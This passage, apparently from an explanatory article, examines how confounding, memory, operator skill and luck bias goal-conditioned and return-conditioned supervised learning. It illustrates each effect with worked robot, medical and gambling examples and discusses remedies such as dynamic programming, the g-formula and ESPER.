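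| Policy | Feels the wind? | Share of runs by bridge | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge when calm, detour when windy | Yes | 50% | 90% |
| The operator | Yes | 50% | 85% |
| Always the detour | No | 0% | 80% |
| Copy the operator's overall mix of routes | No | 50% | 65% |
| GCSL, sampled | No | 53% | 64% |
| GCSL, greedy | No | 100% | 50% |

A robot without a wind sensor cannot match the operator's 85%, however well it is trained. Its best policy is to take the detour every time, which falls five percentage points short. The sampled policy loses another 16 points, and the greedy policy another 30, because they learned the wrong thing from the log.

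The sampled policy does slightly worse than blindly copying the operator's mix of routes, although Eysenbach and colleagues proved that reweighting by success never makes a policy worse. Their formula, applied to the logged success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, predicts that 85.3% of runs will arrive. The proof assumes that the recorded state is enough for the logged success rates to hold under the new policy. That assumption fails here, so the theorem doesn't apply.

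Russo's warning sign is a policy that hardly changes, and it appears here because the bridge's share rises only from 50% to 53%. Switching entirely to the detour would raise arrivals from 65% to 80%, but a designer who saw such a small change in the policy would probably conclude that the choice of route makes little difference.

### Normalisation, more data and larger models

Normalisation doesn't change the routes' relative scores in this log, because the operator used each route half the time. Dividing by the behaviour policy gives 0.53 / 0.5 = 1.06 for the bridge and 0.47 / 0.5 = 0.94 for the detour. These ratios are proportional to the logged success rates of 0.9 and 0.8, so the bridge still comes first.

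More data makes the wrong answer more likely. With 20 logged runs of each route, the detour would have more arrivals by luck about one time in eight, but with 500 runs of each, that would almost never happen. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) make the general point in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that a larger confounded dataset only brings the estimate closer to a biased value.

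A larger network doesn't help either. The training score is highest when the policy gives the bridge a probability of 0.53, and a small network can already represent that number. No method that uses only this log could do better, because a different world would produce every combination of route and outcome just as often as the original one. In that world, the wind has no effect, the bridge succeeds 90% of the time, and the operator tosses a coin to choose the route. The robot should take the bridge there but the detour in the original world.

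*Uncertainty-aware Causal Decision Making via Effect Bound Decomposition* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to tell whether a larger sample could settle which action is better. For each data distribution that the sample leaves plausible, the method works out which differences between the actions' effects are possible. More samples probably won't rule out a difference that is possible under every one of these distributions. If such differences include both positive and negative values, the analyst should record more variables or run a randomised trial instead of collecting more of the same data.

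The method needs discrete variables and a causal graph that marks where hidden common causes may act. Someone therefore has to suspect that the operator was reacting to something unrecorded before the calculation can reveal the problem.

The team can compare the two routes with a very small trial. If they send the robot over each route ten times on randomly chosen days, the detour will have more arrivals in about nine out of ten such trials. Those 20 runs are a better guide to which route to take than a million runs from the operator's log.

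Comparing a trial with the log can also reveal an unrecorded cause. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a casino where all the machines have the same average payout when gamblers choose for themselves. The machines also match each other when somebody else sets the choice, but at a different average payout. This difference suggests that the gamblers' own choices carry information about a hidden cause. Similarly, if the bridge succeeds 90% of the time in the log and 50% in a trial, the operator was probably reacting to something the log doesn't record.

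### Better-informed demonstrators

The size of the error depends on how closely the operator's choices follow the wind. Let q be the probability that the operator picks the route that suits the wind, taking the bridge on a calm day and the detour on a windy one. The example so far has q = 0.9. Because calm and windy days are equally common, a fraction q of the bridge runs are on calm days. So P(g | bridge) = q, while P(g | detour) stays at 0.8. The ranking reverses in favor of the bridge once q exceeds 0.8.

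| q | Operator arrives | Bridge's success rate in the log | Sampled GCSL arrives | Greedy GCSL arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 75% | 70% | 66% | 80% |
| 0.9 | 85% | 90% | 64% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 90% | 100% | 63% | 50% |

The better the operator judges the wind, the worse the trained policy performs, because the log contains fewer of the bridge route's failures. An operator who ignored the wind would arrive only 65% of the time, but the log would accurately show how often each route succeeds. If the operator judged the wind perfectly, the log would contain no failures on the bridge route at all.

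We should expect q to be above 0.8 in a log that contains bridge runs. Suppose the operator relies on a wind gauge that is right with probability q, and takes the bridge whenever it reads "calm". On those days the bridge succeeds with probability q, and the detour would succeed with probability 0.8. An operator who wants to arrive should therefore follow the gauge only if q is above 0.8, which is also when the log becomes misleading. If q is lower, a sensible operator always takes the detour, so the log contains no bridge runs. The log ranks the routes correctly only if the operator uses the bridge when they shouldn't, or has another reason to use it, such as saving time.

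This problem affects anyone who collects demonstrations from the most capable source available. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) points out that offline data may come from agents with privileged sensors, whose decisions reflect information the learner won't have. Huang and colleagues simulated a maze with this structure, and the policy cloned from relabelled runs never took the safe detour and succeeded 34.7% of the time.

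### When the ranking survives

Confounding does not always lead to a bad decision. At q = 0.7, the log overstates the bridge's success rate by 20 percentage points. That would be a serious error in a study of the bridge's safety, but the detour still ranks first, and the greedy policy always takes it. With two actions, the ranking stays correct as long as the log does not overstate the worse action's success rate, relative to the better one's, by more than the true gap between them. Here the true gap is 0.3, and the log overstates the bridge's relative success rate by q − 0.5.

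The sampled policy has no such margin. It chooses actions in proportion to their estimated success, so any overestimate of the bridge's success makes it take the bridge in more runs. Its arrivals therefore fall steadily down the table, while the greedy policy's drop all at once.

Confounding can even improve the learned policy. If the detour succeeded only 40% of the time, the bridge, at 50%, would be the better choice for a robot that cannot feel the wind. GCSL would take the bridge 69% of the time if trained on the operator's log at q = 0.9, but only 56% of the time if trained on a log from someone who chose by coin toss. It would therefore arrive slightly less often with the coin-toss log.

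Fernández-Loría and Provost use cases like these to argue more generally that a biased estimate does no harm if it falls on the correct side of the threshold that determines the decision. Unbiased data usually come from experiments, which are expensive and therefore small, while confounded records are cheaper and more plentiful. A large confounded dataset has less random error, and this advantage can outweigh its bias. At q = 0.7, a log with several thousand runs of each route would almost always rank the routes correctly, while the trial with ten runs of each would fail to do so about one time in ten.

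They support a related claim, that a model can rank people well while predicting the wrong quantity, with data on nearly 14 million users to whom an advertising platform had shown ads at random. One model estimated how much an ad would raise a user's chance of "converting", the response the advertiser wanted. Another predicted only how likely the user was to convert without an ad. Choosing whom to target with the second model worked at least as well as with the first at any given cost. Because the ads were shown at random, the experiment does not test what happens when the targeting was confounded.

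Their argument is also more convincing for advertising than for the robot. They suggest that confounding may be strongest among likely buyers, who may also be the people an ad influences most. The bias would then exaggerate real differences. The robot, however, has to compare two actions in the same situation, and a competent operator inflates the success rate of the action that depends on feeling the wind, which the robot cannot do. To rely on the ranking of actions despite the bias, a designer needs some reason beyond the log to think that the bias is small or favors the better action.

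### Goal-conditioned learning in healthcare

In *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL*, Malenica and Murphy (2023) study when causal biases in training lead greedy goal-conditioned supervised learning to a poor policy. From theory and experiments, they conclude that such algorithms can learn poor policies when the data follow certain causal graphs. They consider this a particular concern in healthcare and mobile health, where unmeasured confounding is common.

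Another version of their abstract, titled *Causality of GCRL*, puts more weight on selection bias. It warns that conditioning on a collider can bias the learned policy, and mentions experiments both with every variable measured and with some unmeasured. In the bridge example, the error arises because the operator reacted to the wind. If the operator had chosen by coin toss, all the successful bridge runs would still have been in calm weather, but the bridge's success rate in the log would have been the correct 50%.

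The work was an early step, and Malenica and Murphy write that they "begin exploring" the question. It was one of six contributed talks at a workshop on goal-conditioned reinforcement learning. NeurIPS's *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2023) invited two-page reports or five-minute videos for the workshop and limited final papers to four pages.

Medicine can also produce the opposite error, in which the better action looks worse. In Da Costa Cunha and colleagues' version of the doctor example, doctors sense how severe a case is, but the records omit it. Suppose half of all patients are severe cases. Aggressive treatment raises their chance of recovery from 30% to 50%, and everyone else's from 80% to 90%. Because the treatment is hard on patients, doctors give it to 90% of severe cases and 10% of the others.

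In the records, 54% of patients recover after aggressive treatment and 75% after gentle treatment. If doctors treated every patient aggressively, 70% would recover, compared with 55% if they treated every patient gently. A greedy GCSL policy conditioned on recovery would choose gentle treatment for everyone, including those the doctors were right to treat aggressively.

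## How do earlier states and the identity of the logging agent confound later outcomes?

When a run involves several decisions, each state affects both what the agent does next and where it can still get to, so earlier states can confound later outcomes. With S₁ and S₂ for the states, A₁ and A₂ for the actions and G for the outcome, the causal graph for two decisions is:

- S₁ → A₁
- S₁ → S₂ and A₁ → S₂
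- S₂ → A₂
- S₂ → G and A₂ → G

The second action has a backdoor path to the outcome, A₂ ← S₂ → G. For example, a robot already near a door is more likely both to reach for the handle and to get through. Conditioning on S₂ blocks this path and any longer one, because the only arrow into A₂ comes from S₂. A GCSL policy does this automatically because it takes the state as input. If a single agent made the log and reacted only to the recorded state, P(g | s, a) is the true success rate of taking action a in state s and then continuing as that agent did.

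Many logs come from agents that remember things, or from several agents with different aims and abilities. Both add arrows to the graph.

### What the agent remembered

Suppose the robot that has to cross the river measures the wind at its depot before setting off, and the wind stays the same all day. At the river, the operator remembers the reading, but the policy's input contains only the robot's position and speed. The reading is part of S₁, so the graph gains the arrows S₁ → A₂ and S₁ → G. The path A₂ ← S₁ → G stays open when the policy conditions on S₂ alone. The bridge appears to succeed 90% of the time, just as it did when nobody recorded the wind.

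This case is easy to repair because the log contains the reading. If the designer adds it to the input at the river, the policy learns separately from the successful runs on calm and windy days. On calm days, 450 of those 490 runs used the bridge, and on windy days all 360 used the detour. The sampled policy then arrives 89% of the time and the greedy one 90%, compared with 85% for the operator.

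Leaving an earlier observation out of the input biases the success rates only if the observation influenced the operator's action and also affects the outcome other than through the current state or that action. There is no bias if the operator remembered the observation but it has no such separate effect, or if it affects the outcome but the operator ignored it.

### Who made the run

An agent's skill or commanded goal can influence every action in a run. If K denotes either one, the graph gains arrows from K to A₁ and A₂, which open the path A₁ ← K → A₂ → G. The first action then predicts the outcome partly because it carries information about K, which also influences the second action. Relabelling discards the commanded goal, and pooling runs from many operators discards information about their skill.

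Andrychowicz and colleagues defend relabelling on the grounds that the commanded goal does not affect how the world responds. That defence holds only for the next state, because the command also affects the agent's later actions and, through them, where the run ends.

Suppose a robot has to reach a hall and then dock with a charger there. It can get to the hall over a kerb, which works 80% of the time, or up a ramp, which always works. In the hall, a slow approach always docks and a fast one never does. Skilled operators take the kerb and approach slowly. Unskilled operators take the ramp and approach slowly only 20% of the time. With 500 runs from each group, the log looks like this:

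| Operator (not in the log) | First action | Runs | Reach the hall | Approach slowly and dock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | Kerb | 500 | 400 | 400 |
| Unskilled | Ramp | 500 | 500 | 100 |

The success rate is 80% after the kerb and 20% after the ramp. Of the 500 successful runs, 400 began with the kerb, so the trained policy takes the kerb 80% of the time. Once in the hall, it always approaches slowly because every successful run did, so it docks in 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 100% = 84% of runs. The greedy policy always takes the kerb and docks 80% of the time. A policy that always took the ramp and approached slowly would dock every time.

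The log contains every state and every action, and no wind or other hidden condition affects the robot. The ramp looks bad only because the people who used it tended to make a later mistake that the trained policy would not repeat. A designer could easily miss the problem, since 84% is higher than either group of operators achieved.

Recording each operator's skill doesn't solve the problem. If skill becomes an input and the designer asks for skilled behaviour, the policy always takes the kerb and docks in only 80% of runs. Backdoor adjustment isn't possible either, because it needs the success rate of skilled operators on the ramp, and none of them used it. Imitating the unskilled operators' successes would work perfectly, since all 100 of those runs combined the ramp with a slow approach, but a designer who compares success rates of 80% and 20% has no reason to ask for that. If a few skilled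 operators had used the ramp, recording skill would have shown how well the ramp works for them.

### Working backwards from the goal

*Dynamic programming* finds the right answer from the same log without knowing anyone's skill. It estimates what each action does in each state, then works backwards from the goal:

1. In the hall, a slow approach docks every time and a fast one never does. The best action is the slow approach, so being in the hall is worth 1.
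2. At the start, the kerb leads to the hall 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
3. The ramp always leads to the hall, so it is worth 1 × 1 = 1.

GCSL differs from this in one factor. For the first action, its success rate is

P(g | s₁, a₁) = Σ P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · P(a₂ | s₁, a₁, s₂) · P(g | s₂, a₂),

summed over the possible second states and second actions. The middle factor is how often the logging agent chose a₂ after having chosen a₁, and skill enters through it. Operators who had come over the kerb approached slowly every time, compared with 20% of those who had used the ramp. Dynamic programming replaces this factor with the action that the new policy will actually take.

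Several other quantities could reasonably claim to be the value of the first action:

| What happens in the hall | Kerb | Ramp |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever chose the first action carries on (the log's success rate) | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Somebody else sets the first action, then the operator carries on | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| The robot follows the average of all recorded choices in the hall | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| The robot takes the best action | 0.80 | 1.00 |

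The second row is the plain P(g | do(a₁)). Setting the first action from outside makes it uninformative about skill, so 60% of the operators who reach the hall by each route approach slowly. The third row uses the log's overall share of slow approaches, 500 out of 900. Only the first row, which GCSL uses, ranks the kerb above the ramp. Normalisation doesn't change the order, because operators used each route equally often.

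Dynamic programming needs the log to cover each useful step, but the steps don't have to occur in the same run. It also needs the chances of each next state to depend only on the recorded state and action, whoever is acting. If skilled operators were also better at a "slow approach" in ways that the log doesn't record, the step from the hall to the charger would be confounded, and working backwards would carry the error to the start.

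### Is a mixture of agents equivalent to one average agent?

Eysenbach and colleagues state that the pooled runs match their averaged policy β(a | s) both in how often each state and action occurs and in the distribution of future outcomes given a state and an action. The first claim is correct, but the second is not true in general.

Suppose two corridors lead from a lobby to the same hall, where the left door opens into the office and the right door into the storeroom. Half of the robots are sent to the office and take the left corridor, then the left door. The other half are sent to the storeroom and take the right corridor, then the right door. In the pooled log, every run through the left corridor ends in the office, and no run through the right corridor does.

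The averaged policy chooses left half the time in both the lobby and the hall. It visits each place and takes each action as often as the mixture does, and it has the same one-half chance of reaching the office from the lobby. But its chance of reaching the office is one half after *either* corridor, whereas in the log it is 1 after the left corridor and 0 after the right. This is because an agent in the log keeps its command from one decision to the next, while the averaged policy in effect draws a new command each time.

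Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) make the same objection in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. The theorem behind the claim guarantees only that the averaged policy visits each state as often as the mixture does, with visits weighted by the discount. They prove with a five-state example that the averaged policy's futures can differ from the mixture's even when one conditions on the state alone. In it, one agent travels from state 2 to state 5 and the other from state 1 to state 4, both through state 3. Neither goes from 2 to 4, but the averaged policy sometimes does.

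What pooled data actually contain is

P(g | s, a) = Σ_h P(h | s, a) · Q_h(s, a),

where h is the agent (or its command) and Q_h(s, a) is the success rate when that agent takes a and then continues in its own way. This is the same pattern as the hidden wind, with the agent as the hidden variable. Eysenbach and colleagues' negative results stand, because they prove them in a problem with one decision, where nothing comes afterwards. Over several decisions, however, the ratio they use for normalisation is not the Q-value of the averaged policy. For the docking robot, that Q-value favours the ramp by 0.56 to 0.44, while the ratio favours the kerb by four to one.

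### Stitching

The corridors cause no harm as long as both are always open. Suppose instead that the left corridor is blocked one day in five, and that a blockage ends the run. The best way to the office is now the right corridor followed by the left door. No robot in the log took that route, so GCSL gives the right corridor a probability of zero for office requests and reaches the office 80% of the time. A larger log of the same kind would not change this. Dynamic programming finds the better route because both halves are in the log.

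Researchers call this ability *stitching*. Ghugare and colleagues point out that the word covers several abilities. One is preferring a good path that is rare in the data, as with the ramp and the slow approach. Another is finding a path between two places that no run ever connected, as with the corridors. They study the second, which they describe as a form of generalisation because the learner has seen the start and the goal many times, but never in the same run.

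To test this, Ghugare and colleagues trained Decision Transformer and RvS, a similar method with a simpler network, to steer a ball or a four-legged robot through mazes. The standard datasets for these mazes were a poor test because most of the start–goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in training. So they collected new data in which each policy kept to its own region, with a small overlap between regions, and tested on pairs from different regions. Both methods struggled. Giving Decision Transformer ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers made no difference, as we would expect if the problem lies in what the training estimates.

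Their remedy keeps the supervised objective and changes the goals in the training examples:

1. Group the states in the log into clusters of nearby states.
2. Take an ordinary example with a state, an action and a relabelled goal.
3. Half of the time, pick another state from the same cluster as the goal, usually from a different run.
4. Replace the goal with a state that came later in that other run.

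For the corridors, this produces the missing example. One robot goes right to reach the hall and another goes from the hall to the office, so "right" becomes a recorded action for reaching the office. The change raised RvS's success rate on five of the six maze tasks and on all four tasks that used camera images. The method needs a measure of which states are close together, and a bad measure would join runs that don't meet.

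The method also only partly solves the docking problem. Among examples whose goal was swapped in the hall, the ramp accounts for 56%, because a swapped goal comes from a random run through the hall. These examples are mixed with ordinary ones, in which the kerb is four times as common as the ramp. It breaks the link between the first action and the skill behind the second, but does not select the best continuation.

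Two later methods try to do that by conditioning on the best result in the data. In *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the recorded runs earned 75, 80 and 81. An ordinary return-conditioned policy can at best repeat the run that earned 81, although combining actions from different runs would earn more. Their method conditions each action on the highest return that any recorded run went on to earn from the current state. They prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as any that an ordinary return-conditioned method could produce. But on the docking log, both the kerb and the ramp were followed by success at least once, so the target return at the start is the same as before and the policy still chooses the kerb 80% of the time. They also prove that a version that looks several steps ahead can,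 with enough steps, find the best policy the data support, as dynamic programming does.

Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, do something similar with goals. They estimate the probability of reaching the goal after each action, then have the policy choose the action with the highest estimate. Their example has two runs that cross at a middle state, only one of which reaches the goal. They give the other run's first action a value of one half, which is its value under the averaged policy. The goal never follows that action in either run, so an estimator fitted to the futures within each run would return zero unless its network generalised across them. The method did outperform earlier supervised ones on Ghugare and colleagues' datasets, so some such generalisation probably occurs. On the docking log,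 however, the kerb has the highest estimated probability, 0.8.

In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested how much generalisation one can expect from a network, using a grid where an agent carries boxes to target squares. They compared *temporal difference* methods, which update the value of a state from the estimated value of the next one, with *Monte Carlo* methods, which learn only from how whole runs ended. Temporal difference learning is the usual way to do approximate dynamic programming with a neural network.

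In one task, training moved boxes between adjacent quarters of the board and the test asked for a diagonal move. With one box, the temporal difference method was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did far worse on the test than in training. With four boxes, the temporal difference method also fell to zero. Agents often moved one box towards the final quarter too early and ended up in arrangements they had never seen. In a second task, training started with some boxes already in place and the test started with none. Most of the Monte Carlo methods did nearly as well as the temporal difference method on this task, and larger networks narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both kinds of method.

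Bortkiewicz and colleagues' agents collected their own data as they learned, and their networks estimated the value of actions instead of imitating recorded ones. These differences may explain why their result seems to conflict with the finding that extra layers did nothing for Decision Transformer. Ghugare and colleagues' result is more relevant to a policy cloned from an old log. Neither experiment varied the skill of the agents that produced the data, so they don't show how a large network would handle the docking problem.

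### The g-formula

Epidemiologists faced a version of this problem decades ago, in studies of treatments that doctors adjust as a patient's condition changes. *Probabilistic evaluation of sequential plans from causal models with hidden variables* (Pearl and Robins, 2013), which dates from 1995, describes it as evaluating a new plan by watching other planners whose reasons are only partly known. In its example, doctors prescribe a drug to AIDS patients at two times, x₁ and x₂. The drug prevents a type of pneumonia, z, and the second doctor checks for pneumonia before deciding on x₂. Pneumonia is also a sign of a weak immune system, which can cause death.

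Pneumonia is therefore an effect of the first treatment and a cause of the second. If the analyst ignores pneumonia, the second treatment looks harmful, because doctors give it to sicker patients. If the analyst compares only patients with the same pneumonia status, the comparison leaves out any benefit the first treatment had by preventing pneumonia.

Robins's *g-formula* gives pneumonia a different role in each factor:

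P(y | do(x₁), do(x₂)) = Σ_z P(y | z, x₁, x₂) · P(z | x₁).

The first factor is the survival rate among patients with a given pneumonia status. The second weights each status by how common it is after the first treatment, before the second doctor chooses. Suppose that 20% of patients develop pneumonia after a first dose, and that with a second dose, 50% of patients with pneumonia and 90% of the others survive. Giving everyone both doses would save 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 90% = 82% of patients. But if doctors gave the second dose to 90% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others, only 62% of those who received both doses would survive.

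For longer plans, the formula adds one weight for each step, and each weight depends only on earlier observations and earlier actions. Pearl and Robins give a condition under which this is valid, often known as the *sequential backdoor condition*. For each action in the plan, the analyst needs a set of recorded variables that passes two tests:

1. None of the variables is an effect of that action.
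2. Together with the earlier actions and the variables chosen for them, the set blocks every backdoor path from the action to the outcome. For this test, the analyst first erases all arrows into the *later* actions, because the plan will set those too.

Erasing these arrows makes the docking problem solvable. The path from the first action to the outcome was kerb ← skill → approach → docked, and it disappears once the plan also sets the approach. The path from the second action is approach ← skill → kerb → hall → docked, and conditioning on the first action and the hall blocks it. So the analyst can compute the effect of a whole plan from the log without a record of skill. This gives 0.8 for the kerb with a slow approach and 1 for the ramp with a slow approach. When the recorded state contains everything that matters for what comes next, dynamic programming computes the same sum one step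 at a time and picks the best action at each.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in this form it covers plans that fix every action in advance. A goal-conditioned policy instead chooses its actions as it sees each state. *Identifying Dynamic Sequential Plans* (2012) extends the approach to plans that respond to observed states, using existing algorithms for identifying causal effects to express the probability of an outcome in terms of the recorded data.

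The condition fails when the wind at the river is unrecorded, because no set of recorded variables blocks the path through the wind from the choice of route to arrival. If the log contains an earlier observation, such as the depot reading, that the agent used and that also affects the outcome in some other way, the analyst must include it.

### The cost of adding history

Designers rarely know what an operator remembered, but giving the policy the whole history is not a safe default, because extra inputs can make an imitated policy much worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a network that learns to drive from images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because drivers usually brake for more than a moment, the light predicts braking very well, and the network learns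 to brake when the light is on. On the road it then fails to brake for a pedestrian, since the light is off until it brakes. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake in response to the pedestrian, and it drives well.

To test this, they trained pairs of identical networks on the same expert demonstrations. In each pair, one network also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol drawn in the corner of the screen. The other received random noise instead of the number, or the image without the symbol. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, controlling a simulated hopping robot and playing three Atari games. All the networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations they had not seen. But the networks that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform the tasks as well as the others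 or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

De Haan and colleagues also cite results from an earlier study by Wang and others, who trained driving policies in a realistic video game with and without a record of the car's recent path:

| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on new demonstrations (perplexity) | 0.83 | 0.99 |
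| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The policy without history did better on all three driving measures, although the collision counts varied a lot between runs. A designer who chose between the two policies by prediction error would pick the one that drives worse.

This error differs from confounding between action and outcome. The network misidentifies what caused the expert's action, even if all the expert's actions are good. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, because a longer history can close a backdoor path but also give the network a shortcut. In the river example, the designer would do best to add the wind reading from the depot and leave out the operator's recent steering.

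De Haan and colleagues search for the right inputs by training one network with random subsets of its inputs hidden, so that it contains a policy for every subset. They then run some of these policies in the environment and use the total rewards to work out which inputs help. On the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this identified the correct inputs within tens of episodes. Asking the expert what to do in selected situations also worked on those two tasks, but not on the Atari games. A stored log is not enough for either approach, because the first requires acting in the environment and the second requires an expert who can still answer questions.

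De Haan and colleagues report that Codevilla and others later confirmed the effect in realistic driving. Ghugare and colleagues found related shortcuts in goal-conditioned policies. They trained Decision Transformer ten times on a five-state problem that required stitching, and three models succeeded. Those three had learned to ignore the goal in the starting state, where the recorded agents had always made the same move, which happened to be the right one. The other seven ignored the state and made the move that had always gone with that goal in the data. When they changed the data so that the right move from the starting state depended on the goal, all ten models failed.

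## Why can conditioning on success reward luck even when actions were randomised?

Randomising the actions removes confounding, because nothing that affects the outcome can then influence the choice of action. Suppose the operator who steers the robot across the river tosses a coin to pick the route and ignores the wind. If 1,000 runs follow the expected proportions exactly, they come out like this:

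| Wind | Route | Runs | Arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | Bridge | 250 | 250 |
| Calm | Detour | 250 | 200 |
| Strong | Bridge | 250 | 0 |
| Strong | Detour | 250 | 200 |

In the whole log, the route is independent of the wind, since half of the runs on each route were on calm days. But among the 650 runs that arrived, all of the bridge runs and only half of the detour runs were on calm days. Arrival is a collider, an effect of both the route and the wind, so selecting on it makes the two dependent. A model of the world fitted to the arrivals alone would predict that the bridge always works.

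### Yes-or-no goals

With one decision and a yes-or-no goal, this dependence does not change which action ranks first. GCSL trained on this log takes the bridge in 250/650, or 38%, of runs. Normalisation divides each route's share by how often the operator chose that route, which was 50% for both. This gives scores of 0.77 for the bridge and 1.23 for the detour, in the same proportion as the true success rates of 0.5 and 0.8. Failed runs are missing from the arrivals but still count towards the number of times the operator tried each route, so a route that often fails gets a lower score.

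The ranking is correct because the designer needs to know only each action's probability of success, and a randomised log gives an unbiased estimate of it. That probability is no longer enough when the requested outcome is a number.

### Exact returns

A return-conditioned policy follows the same Bayes formula as GCSL, with the goal being a total reward R equal to a requested amount r. After normalisation, it ranks actions by P(R = r | s, a), their chance of earning exactly r. The designer usually wants the highest *average* return, which is the sum of r′ · P(R = r′ | s, a) over every possible return r′. The policy uses only the probability of the requested return, so the rest of the distribution, including the losses, doesn't affect the ranking.

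Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can’t Count on Luck*, illustrate this with a gambling problem. The agent picks one of three actions, and the log contains each of them equally often, chosen at random:

| Action | Possible returns | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Large gamble | 5 or −15, equally likely | −5 |
| Small gamble | 1 or −6, equally likely | −2.5 |
| Safe option | 1 every time | 1 |

A policy conditioned on a return of 1 imitates the runs that returned 1, which are all of the safe runs and half of the small gambles. It therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is (1/3 × −2.5) + (2/3 × 1) = −0.17, although the safe action always returns 1.

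Taking the most probable action would solve the problem for that request, but not for a request of 5. Only large gambles earned 5, so the policy always takes the large gamble and averages −5. The common practice of setting the reward input to its maximum therefore selects the worst action available, and more data would not change this.

*Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a larger prize. One action has a 1% chance of earning 100 and otherwise earns nothing, while the other always earns 10. A policy conditioned on a return of 100 takes the first action and earns 1 on average.

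Asking for a return of *at least* some amount makes the goal yes-or-no, but which action ranks first then depends on the threshold. In the gambling problem, the safe option ranks first at a threshold of 1, because it always succeeds while each gamble succeeds half the time, but the large gamble ranks first at a threshold of 2.

Some failures that researchers attribute to luck are caused by how often the logging agent chose each action. Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues test a choice between two arms of a slot machine. One pays out with probability 1 − p and the other with probability p, but the logging agent pulls the better arm only a fraction p of the time. With p = 0.1, winning pulls of each arm make up 9% of all pulls, so a policy conditioned on winning picks each arm half the time. Dividing each arm's share of wins by how often the agent pulled it restores the true ratio of nine to one.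 This correction doesn't help in the gambling problem because its log already contains each action equally often.

### Which outcomes can a policy reliably produce?

Paster and colleagues define an outcome as *consistently achievable* if the policy trained to produce it does so every time. Their Theorem 2.1 claims that an outcome z has this property exactly when conditioning on it leaves the transition probabilities unchanged:

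P(next state | history, action) = P(next state | history, action, outcome = z).

The theorem assumes unlimited data and a policy that remembers the whole run so far. In the gambling problem, requests for a return of 1 fail the test. The small gamble pays 1 half the time, but in the runs that earned 1, it paid 1 every time. No policy could reproduce that success rate, because no policy controls how the gamble turns out.

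The condition is enough because the probability of a run is a product of action probabilities and transition probabilities. Training makes the policy's action probabilities match those in the runs that ended in z. If the transition probabilities also match, the policy will produce the same runs with the same frequencies, so all its runs will end in z.

The theorem also claims the converse, that an outcome which fails the test cannot be consistently achievable, but this is too strong. Suppose a lift stops at random on a north or a south landing, and on each landing one of two turns always leads to the office. The logging agent took the correct turn 90% of the time on the north landing and 10% of the time on the south. Then 90% of the runs that reached the office went through the north landing, although the lift stops there only half the time. Conditioning on reaching the office therefore changes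 the transition probabilities, yet a policy trained on the successful runs takes the correct turn on both landings and always arrives. The proof shows that transition probabilities are unchanged among the runs the *trained policy* produces, but then applies that result to the log. Using the test to screen goals would therefore rule out some that the trained policy can reliably achieve.

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues found a different error in an earlier draft of the theorem, which allowed policies without memory. In their counterexample, an agent picks 0 or 1 twice in a row in a deterministic environment, and the log contains all four combinations equally often. If the outcome label is "the choices matched", a policy without memory trains on the runs 00 and 11. It learns to pick each number half the time at both steps, so its choices match only half the time. Paster and colleagues corrected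 the theorem to require memory, although they report that policies without it work well in practice.

### ESPER

Return fails the test whenever it depends on chance, so Paster and colleagues replace it with a quantity that does not. Their method, ESPER (short for environment-stochasticity-independent representations), has three stages:

1. Sort the runs into clusters. One network assigns each run to a cluster, a second predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. Training rewards the first network when the cluster helps to predict actions and penalises it when the cluster helps to predict next states.
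2. Calculate the average return of the runs in each cluster.
3. Train a policy to predict the recorded action from the state and that average, in place of the return the run actually earned.

In the gambling problem, each cluster that satisfies both aims contains all the runs that took a particular action, whether they won or lost. The clusters' average returns are −5, −2.5 and 1, so a policy conditioned on a return of 1 always takes the safe option. In a deterministic world, luck doesn't affect outcomes, so ESPER can put each run in its own cluster, and the method reduces to ordinary return conditioning.

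The experiments compared ESPER with Decision Transformer and with Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a value-based method that deliberately keeps its value estimates low. The best possible average is 1 in every task:

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 (or at most 0.2) | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper gives two incompatible figures for Decision Transformer on Connect Four, though ESPER did best whichever is correct. The results table lists 0.80, but the text gives an average return of at most 0.2, which corresponds to winning 60% of games. The lower figure is more plausible because a simpler return-conditioned network scored 0.24.

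In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly except that it has a 20% chance of failing to block the rightmost column. Half of the log comes from a nearly optimal player and half from a player who puts every piece in that column, relying on the opponent not to block it. In the simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, the agent wins by building a tile worth 128, and the log mixes a trained agent with a random one. Increasing the 2048 data from 5% to 100% of 5 million steps did not improve return conditioning, but it moved ESPER's average return closer to the target return.

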